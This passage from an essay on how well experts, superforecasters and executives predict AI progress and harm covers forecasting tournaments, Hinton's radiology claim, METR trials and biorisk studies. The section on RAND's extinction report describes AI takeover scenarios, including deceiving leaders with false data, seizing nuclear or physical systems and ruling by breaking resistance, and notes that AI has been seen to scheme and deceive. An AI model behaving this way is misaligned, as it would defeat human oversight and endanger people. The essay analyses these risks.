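Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that somebody who knew nothing would have got by saying 50%. The experts' score is better by 0.12, but that doesn't show they were better forecasters. Suppose that in 2022 the true chance of gold by 2025 was 4%. The superforecasters' 2.3% would then have been closer to the truth than the experts' 8.6%, but they would still have scored worse because the unlikely outcome happened. If AI had fallen short, the superforecasters would have won, with a score of 0.001 to the experts' 0.007. The gold medal does count in the experts' favour, since their forecast made it nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters' did,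 but one event is not enough to rank the two groups.

The experts' lead on AI may also reflect a tendency among specialists to expect a lot from the technology they study, in a field that happened to advance quickly. A different group of experts in the XPT expected more from climate technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The AI experts may instead have understood how quickly models were improving, but four AI questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

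### Earlier forecasts of AI

A year before the XPT, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind with $30,000 in prizes. Forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four tests by the end of June 2022.

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
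| Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The contest forecasters had expected AI to score about 52% on MATH by 2025, so it made nearly four years of expected progress in one. Their forecasts were close on video and slightly too optimistic about resistance to doctored images. The shared error was therefore concentrated in language and mathematics, where larger language models were driving progress, rather than spread across AI.

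When Steinhardt first saw these forecasts in 2021, he was surprised by how much progress on MATH they implied. He would evidently have predicted less accurately than the forecasters he was paying, although he was a specialist who had helped create the test. The XPT result was the opposite, which is a reason to give neither result much weight.

Forecasters have shown real but modest skill on AI questions. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, analysed its own record on AI and found that its combined forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. On yes-or-no questions it reported a Brier score of 0.207 (lower is better), where always saying 50% would give 0.25.

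Researchers' predictions about human-level AI have a longer history and a worse reputation. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when it would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. That interval is convenient for predictors because it is near enough to interest people but too far away for them to be proved wrong soon.

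Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and many people have since cited this as proof that AI researchers have no special knowledge of AI timelines. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. They appeared to have misread a spreadsheet column about the method behind each prediction, and they agreed that the comparison was wrong. The error does not affect the 15-to-25-year pattern, which does not depend on that column.

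### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of what AI researchers expect. In 2016, Grace and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied, about one in five. A 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and a 2023 survey had 2,778, drawn from six conferences and journals. Fewer than 20% of the researchers contacted replied to each of the later surveys, so respondents may not be typical.

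The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that machines working without help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061. The date had barely changed by 2022, when it was 2060, but in 2023 it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and good forecasters do update on news. But the researchers were closer to language models than almost anyone, and much of the progress that went into ChatGPT was in papers they could have read. A date that can jump 13 years when a product comes out was probably never resting on much. (The wider sample in 2023 may account for some of the jump.)

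The wording of the question changes the answer even more. Surveyors asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every job, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, although jobs are made of tasks and the two dates should be close. That 69-year gap is larger than most disagreements between named experts. Respondents also gave later dates when the surveyors named a year and asked for a probability than when they named a probability and asked for a year.

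The same surveys also contain more useful forecasts. In 2016 the researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, such as winning at StarCraft or writing a school essay. Patrick Levermore scored these forecasts in 2023. By his count, the researchers' median dates implied that AI would have reached 9 milestones by then, and it had reached 10. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, or nearer by the same factor. So at that point the researchers had no clear bias towards predicting progress that was too slow or too fast, although their score was not much better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

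Some of the longer-range forecasts have since missed, in both directions. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, around 2050. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90. The respondents also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but none could by then.

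### A panel that keeps answering

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to a standing panel roughly every month. Unlike a one-off survey, this can show whether the same people learn from their mistakes. The panel includes 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 policy specialists, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The organisers set the criteria for resolving each question in advance and pay prizes for accuracy.

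The panel is somewhat skewed. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of the experts invited and 28% of those who responded. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and found that their main results hardly changed.

Economists have a reputation for doubting AI, and industry staff for overselling it. The panel's forecasts don't bear this out. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of professions on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress, 408 comparisons in all. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20 significant differences, and they found 32. With groups this small, moderate differences could have escaped notice. But the experts disagreed widely within each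 profession, so knowing that a panellist is an economist says little about what she expects. (As a body, they expected slower progress than the heads of frontier AI companies do.)

Superforecasters gave much the same forecasts as the experts on 69% of those questions. They expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%.

Early results again seem to show AI progressing faster than forecast. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives the median expert's forecast as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. A reader pointed out below the article that the section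 had only 15 problems, so the panel's forecasts for 2026 and 2030 differ by only about three problems.

The panel did no better at forecasting "time horizon", a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in spring 2026 the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase that the panel expected by December had already happened.

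The panellists have raised their estimates of AI's impact. The same survey repeated a 2025 exercise that asked them to place AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 stands for inventions like the credit card and 8 for electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which fits what Mellers and her colleagues found about their readiness to update. On one question, they now expect faster progress than the experts do. They expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028, while the median expert says 2030.

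### The Riemann hypothesis

The panel's most striking test so far comes from pure mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, LEAP's members estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the others. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median expert forecast of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter 10% or less.

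On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes a proof of roughly 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

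The panel gave a 20% chance to something that took 14 months instead of five years. If the question resolves as yes by 2030, the median expert will score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and a panellist who said 50% will score 0.25.

However, LEAP's question required more than AI finding a proof. Under its rules, the Clay Mathematics Institute has to report that there is a solution, and most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have come about without the AI. The institute's own rules for awarding a prize require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and defended the "unhurried nature" of the institute's evaluation.

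Some forecasters anticipated this. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He read the prize rules, concluded that the two-year wait made a resolution by 2027 almost impossible, and lowered his forecast to 2%. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040. He may well get an excellent score on the 2027 question even if AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. He would deserve that score for reading the rules carefully, but it wouldn't show whether he foresaw what AI could do.

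The 2040 forecast is a better guide to what the experts believed about AI, because the two-year wait in the prize rules hardly matters over 15 years. The median expert gave a 40% chance that AI would not substantially help with any of the six remaining problems by 2040. Many of the sceptics argued that current models could only recombine known techniques, an objection unrelated to the prize rules, and one specialist wrote that AI seemed unable to do this kind of creative mathematics "at all".

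Knowledge of mathematics did not prevent this error. One doubter cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about these problems. The president understood the problems as well as anyone, but the forecast also depended on how fast the models were improving. Mayland, who is not a professional mathematician, gave most weight to a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the seven problems, and he concentrated on judging how credible it was.

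An open crowd did about as well as the selected panel. On the Metaculus page *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave AI a 26.5% chance of doing so before 2030. Their question was stricter than the panel's because it required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

AI specialists have at most a slight advantage over superforecasters in predicting test scores and similar measures of AI capability. The evidence for this advantage comes mainly from four related questions from 2022, and the advantage had largely disappeared by 2025. The error the two groups share is much larger than the difference between them. Since 2021, someone who took either group's median forecast for language, code or mathematics and assumed faster progress would usually have been more accurate than both groups. There isn't similar evidence for making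 this correction to forecasts about robots or resistance to deliberate deception, and it will stop working if forecasters learn to make it themselves.

### From test scores to practical effects

A forecaster who learned from all this to expect more of AI would have done badly at predicting the result of an experiment that METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers from large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. Before the experiment, METR collected predictions of how the tools would affect the programmers' work.

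| Who predicted | Expected change in time taken with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less |
| The programmers themselves | 24% less |
| **Measured result** | **19% more** |

The economists predicted that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take about 61 minutes with it, but it took about 119. Because the study included so few programmers, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, though even a 2% slowdown is far from the forecasts.

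The two groups of experts came from very different fields but made almost the same mistake. They knew that AI did well on programming tests, and probably based their forecasts on that. Those tests mostly consist of self-contained problems that a computer can mark. But the programmers in the trial were changing huge codebases that they had known for years, and their colleagues would hold the changes to set standards. So a partly correct suggestion from an AI could take them more time to check and repair than it saved.

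The programmers knew all this and their forecasts were still wrong. Even after finishing the work, they mistakenly estimated that AI had made them 20% faster. They had used the tools for weeks but never saw how long each task would have taken without AI, so they had no feedback, in Kahneman and Klein's sense, to learn from. An employer therefore can't rely on employees' own estimates to find out whether AI is speeding them up.

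METR's later work suggests that the slowdown did not last. METR began a second round in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers, and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR warned that the estimates probably understated the time saved, because many programmers withheld tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, so the tasks on which AI helped most were the most likely to be missing.

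The direction of the experts' forecast may thus have become right within a year or so, but the forecast was about the tools of early 2025 and was wrong about them. Their mistake seems to have been to assume that a new ability turns into useful work straight away. METR measured rapid growth in the tasks that AI could complete on tests in the same months that it measured a slowdown in practice.

No profession has yet proved better than another at forecasting AI's practical effects. The trial covered one kind of work and included no superforecasters, so it can't show whether they would have been more careful. A LEAP question about driverless cars may show this. These cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The experts' median forecast is 7.3% for 2027 and 20% for 2030, while the superforecasters' median for 2030 is 8%. Mayland assumed that the share would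 double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and about 17% in 2030. He thought the experts were paying too little attention to regulators and to the work of expanding city by city. The 2027 figures will be the first good test of whether he is right.

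## Does knowing how AI works qualify someone to judge the harm it will do?

Nine years before METR's trial, Geoffrey Hinton made a forecast about medicine that relied on much the same assumption as the experts' forecasts about programmers. Enough time has now passed to check his forecast in detail.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016, Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other scans (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already" (Inside Story). People who mock the prediction tend to leave out the ten-year estimate, but ten years have now passed too.

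The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would take over diagnosis from images, which Gans considers within Hinton's expertise. Hinton also advised that people stop training radiologists, but that advice depended on many things he had no special knowledge of.

The prediction was fairly accurate. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a model researchers released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists. American regulators had cleared about 1,400 AI medical devices by early 2026, and Knowable Magazine reports that about three-quarters were for radiology.

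But most of these programs check for a single finding on a single type of scan, such as lung nodules on a chest CT. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even part of a day's work. Their accuracy can also drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a new hospital, and one radiologist told Mousa about a model that mislabels surgical staples as bleeding. So Hinton was right about many well-defined findings but too optimistic about the whole task of reading scans.

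The advice turned out much worse. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and vacancy rates were the highest ever. Mousa reports that average pay had risen 48% in ten years. The Mayo Clinic employs 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

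Part of the explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. In 2012 researchers followed staff radiologists at three hospitals and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent more on supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. (One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read, so the share may be higher today.)

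Demand for scans also rises when radiologists can read them faster. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists read scans much faster, and doctors ordered more of them. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%. If software took over all the reading, a department with 100 radiologists would have work for 64. If doctors again ordered 60% more scans, and the radiologists' remaining work grew at the same rate, the department would need 64 × 1.6, or about 102.

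The law and insurance also slowed the adoption of medical AI. US regulators ask for much stronger evidence from software that works without a doctor than from software that assists one. Many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm a great many patients.

Hinton could have learned much of this in 2016 by asking a breast radiologist. American regulators had approved software for spotting breast cancer in 1998, after promising trials, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of mammograms. But a study of seven clinics that had adopted it found that they did 20% more biopsies without finding any more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts spotted barely half of the cancers, while a second group reading the same films without prompts spotted 68%. Many in the first group seem to have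 taken the absence of a prompt to mean there was no cancer.

Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was bad even if AI could replace many of them today. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, believes it could: "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him in order to disagree. Doctors who ignored Hinton's advice and started training in 2016 qualified in the early 2020s and found plenty of work. If hospitals had followed it, today's shortage would be worse. The Decoder reports that Hinton now says he had the general direction right and that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", which is a reasonable description of what happened but not what he predicted.

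Hinton's biggest mistake was therefore his account of the job. He was closer to right about the technology, and his advice would still have been wrong even with a few more years. But knowing the job would not have been enough to predict the boom. Gans found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it. For their book *Prediction Machines*, he and his co-authors later researched what radiologists do and listed five roles in medical imaging that people would keep, but they left open whether radiologists would fill them.

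### Cantrill's argument

Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer, argues that the radiology forecast is one case of a general fault, in which AI researchers use their authority on one kind of system to make claims about others. He published the argument in *Fool's Expertise* on his blog, The Observation Deck, in September 2026, after listening to the podcast in which Jensen Huang dismissed Hinton's warnings. He says interviewers let researchers do this because they don't distinguish between kinds of expertise, and he recommends asking the specialists in each harm pathway.

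He also expects these specialists to be reassuring, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. The radiology case supports his view of whom to ask, but he cites only one social media post for what they would say about engineered pathogens. Other specialists say the opposite. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They argue that a would-be attacker's lack of laboratory practice offers weak protection, because the simplest routes to biological misuse require only basic skills. Readers can't use Cantrill's rule to decide which of these specialists to believe.

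### RAND's extinction report

His best evidence is the RAND study that left out AI experts, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They did not count a disaster as extinction if it left a few thousand people able to rebuild.

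The researchers began with nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, or an AI might deceive leaders with false data or break into the control systems. They concluded that some people would survive even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads.

The researchers found engineered pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, but they thought a combination of pathogens could probably come closer to killing everyone. The AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off, while the power stations and data centres it ran on were losing their staff. The researchers could not rule this out or say whether it was likely.

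The RAND researchers judged that carbon dioxide alone would not be enough to cause human extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They were unsure what AI would add to the threat.

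The report's findings are less comforting than Cantrill suggests when he recommends it as a cure for fear. Its three researchers expected to dismiss all three scenarios they examined, but could firmly dismiss only one. The findings also concern what is possible, not how likely it is, so they neither support nor refute Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: that goal, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer writes that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and that developers have already seen AI scheme and deceive. Knowledge of viruses or warheads doesn't help much in judging whether he is right.

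The demanding standard of extinction also leaves out most of what people fear. A nuclear war that killed billions would not meet it. An AI could also take control without killing everyone, since conquerors usually rule by breaking resistance. Once its control was secure, it could take any further steps as slowly as it liked.

The report is more useful for managing risk than for forecasting it. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures would help against a hostile state or a terrorist group as well as an AI, so a government can adopt them without first predicting what AI will be able to do.

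### When specialists misjudge AI

RAND's researchers avoided predicting AI's abilities. When biosecurity specialists did try to predict them, they made a large error.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The researchers asked everyone to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and then how that probability would change if language models gained various abilities.

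The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

That error about timing also makes the risk estimate wrong. Someone who expects the danger to rise fivefold when AI passes a test, and who thinks AI won't pass until after 2030, will give a low risk estimate for 2028. Once told that AI has already passed, they should by their own reasoning give an estimate five times as high. The biologists could have understood epidemics perfectly and still been wrong about the total risk. The generalists made the same mistake about timing, so a general forecaster would not have corrected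 it.

The researchers asked participants to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that case at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most advanced models closed and made those models' safety restrictions hard to bypass, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. By this estimate, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. That is encouraging, but it assumes that companies and governments would adopt the safeguards, and biologists are not especially well placed to predict whether they would.

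The median expert gave a higher risk if AI passed a written test (1.5%) than if it actually enabled half of non-experts to make influenza (1.25%). This looks odd because the second ability is far more alarming, so its figure should be much higher. The gap is small enough to be noise in a group this size, but it suggests that the experts had no settled view of how test results relate to danger.

### From the written test to the laboratory

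A trial in the summer of 2025 measured part of that relation. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with some safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. There was good reason to expect AI to help, since o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026).

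Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters to predict how many volunteers would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
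| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The people who knew the laboratory work best gave the least accurate forecasts, which does not fit well with Cantrill's view. The ranking is uncertain because there were so few virologists, but the table suggests that their larger error was about beginners rather than AI. The virologists thought almost a third of beginners would succeed with only the internet, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. They expected AI to add about 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' estimate of about 8.

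AI may still have helped the volunteers in the trial. Only nine people finished all three core tasks, too few for a firm comparison. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Volunteers with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. At growing cells, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI. But they had trouble with a task that required choosing the right pieces of DNA, because the models often got them wrong.

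Biologists often say that beginners fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only with practice, which AI may be slow to supply. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the volunteers' conversations with the models and found that bad advice was also to blame. Models released in 2026 gave better advice. A virologist can recognise bad advice, but predicting how quickly the advice will improve requires knowledge of AI. AI had already made a large difference on tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes people with limited biology training who used AI to perform at or above expert level.

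Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters said their estimate would be 0.7% if a later trial found that AI raised beginners' success rate from 5% to 25%.

### A two-part test

Anyone who forecasts harm from AI should be able to give two numbers: the probability that AI will gain a stated capability by a stated date, and the probability of harm if it does. For harm that comes through that capability:

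P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm, given the capability)

This shortens the earlier formula for catastrophe by including the chance that safeguards fail in the second number. In his radiology forecast, Hinton was roughly right to give a high probability to software outperforming radiologists at reading scans, but wrong to treat the end of the profession as nearly certain to follow. The participants in the 2025 biosecurity study got the first number wrong, and nobody knows how accurate their second was.

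Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows what it takes to estimate the second number. He considered attacks by individuals or very small groups, and assumed that AI would enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and would help them plan an attack. He then estimated how many people would have the skill, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. These estimates put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 1.0%, up from 0.15% without the AI.

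His range for the 1.0% figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, so the method doesn't remove the uncertainty, but it lets a critic say which step looks wrong. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate was 0.6%.

Both halves of the estimate also have to refer to the same capability. By mid-2025 AI had matched top virologists on a written test, but in the laboratory trial it had not helped more beginners finish. Righetti's 1.0% assumes AI that really does help people make viruses, so multiplying it by the near-certainty that AI can match virologists on a written test will overstate the risk.

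A hypothetical example shows how much an error in either half of the forecast can distort the result. Suppose the correct probabilities are 80% for the capability and 5% for harm given the capability.

| Forecaster | Capability | Harm, given the capability | Forecast of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on both | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| AI researcher who misjudges the pathway | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Biologist who misjudges AI | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
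| Commentator who misjudges both | 8% | 50% | 4% |

The AI researcher and the biologist are each exactly right about their own subject, but one puts the danger at ten times its true level and the other at a tenth of it. Averaging their totals gives about 20%, five times too high. Combining the researcher's capability estimate with the biologist's harm estimate gives the correct figure of 4%.

The commentator also arrives at 4%, because the two errors cancel out. Anyone who heard only the total would think the commentator as reliable as the forecaster who was correct on both numbers. But when AI gains the capability, the first number becomes 100% for everyone, so the commentator's forecast jumps to 50% and the correct one rises to 5%.

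## Does commercial success show good judgement about the future?

Executives who speak about AI risk often have neither a researcher's knowledge of the technology nor a forecaster's record of scored predictions. Their claim to authority rests on having made large, successful bets on the future, as does much of Jensen Huang's authority. If commercial success did show good judgement about the future, it would be a convenient credential, because profits and share prices are public, while a scientist's judgement about the future is much harder to check.

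### The case for trusting executives

An executive deciding whether to build a factory has to act by a deadline on incomplete information, often with much of their own wealth in the company's shares. Someone who only writes about the future can hedge, and loses little by being wrong. The executive also finds out from sales whether customers wanted the product. Some business decisions recur often enough to meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition. A retailer who sets prices every week, for example, soon learns what people will pay.

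Executives also know how customers come to use a new technology. Hinton and the experts who forecast the result of METR's trial misjudged this. Someone who had spent ten years selling software to hospitals might have asked Hinton how malpractice insurance would affect hospitals' use of AI.

Competition should also remove people with poor judgement. Companies that guess wrong lose money and their boards replace their leaders, so those who last for decades ought to be better than average. But their success is evidence of good judgement about a new question only if skill matters a lot compared with luck and also applies to that question, which may have little to do with their old business.

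### Founders who succeed twice

If success reflects skill, people who succeed once should tend to succeed again. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, tested this on 8,753 founders of companies backed by venture capital (money from funds that buy stakes in young firms). They counted a company as a success if it had sold shares to the public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. The table gives their estimates after adjusting for factors such as industry, year and the investors' experience.

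| Founder's history | Chance that the company succeeds |
|---|---|
| No earlier company | 20.9% |
| Earlier company failed | 21.8% |
| Earlier company succeeded | 30.3% |

Experience alone added almost nothing to a founder's chance of success, but a past success added about nine percentage points. An investor could expect about 30 of 100 previously successful founders to succeed again, compared with 21 of 100 first-time founders. That is a real advantage, although about 70 of the previously successful founders would still fail.

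Some of the advantage came from good timing. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who had started their first company in a good industry and year were more likely to do so again, so Gompers and colleagues concluded that timing is a skill. This is the best evidence that commercial success can reflect judgement about the future, because a founder who times a market well has made a kind of forecast.

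But the forecast is narrow. About 61% of second companies were in the same industry as the first, so most of these founders were judging a market they already knew. They also only had to foresee what investors would want, since an internet company that went public in 1999 and collapsed in 2001 would count as a success.

A first success can also help cause the second. Good engineers and large customers prefer to work with a founder who has won before, so someone who was only lucky the first time starts the next company with an advantage. Gompers and colleagues found a sign of this. First-time founders had a 20.9% chance of success with highly experienced investors and 14.3% with less experienced ones. For founders who had already succeeded, the investors' experience made almost no difference (32.2% against 31.6%). These founders may have been skilled enough not to need the help, or their reputations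 may already have brought in what a well-connected investor could offer. *Underdogs and One-Hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2023) shows that when one success makes the next more likely, this changes how much a person's results reveal about their competence.

### What a bold success reveals

Famous executives mostly owe their reputations to one or two bets that looked foolish at the time. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and three years of data from a Wall Street Journal survey in which economists forecast interest rates and inflation.

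*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst who correctly called the most unusual outcomes in the survey, six, had the worst accuracy overall. His forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. Another analyst, Sung Won Sohn, came closest in the survey's final period because he expected high inflation when most people expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

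NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* gives Denrell and Fang's explanation that people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict extreme outcomes, because these are so rare, while people who overreact to a single sign predict them often. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 new products become huge hits, and that early customers love 80% of the future hits but also 20% of the other products. They would then love 16 future hits and 196 other products, so a product they love would have only about a 7.5% chance (16 in 212) of becoming a hit.

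A careful forecaster therefore never predicts a hit, and is correct on 980 of the 1,000 products. A rival who trusts the early customers predicts 212 hits and is correct on 800 products, but she can truthfully say that she foresaw 16 of the 20 hits.

The rival might also be the better investor. If every hit returned 30 times the money put in, she could back all 212 products and more than double her money while being wrong about 196 of them. A venture capitalist can deservedly get rich this way without being able to tell a 7% chance from a 70% one. Profit depends on the size of someone's wins as well as how often they are right, so a fortune is poor evidence that their probabilities are accurate.

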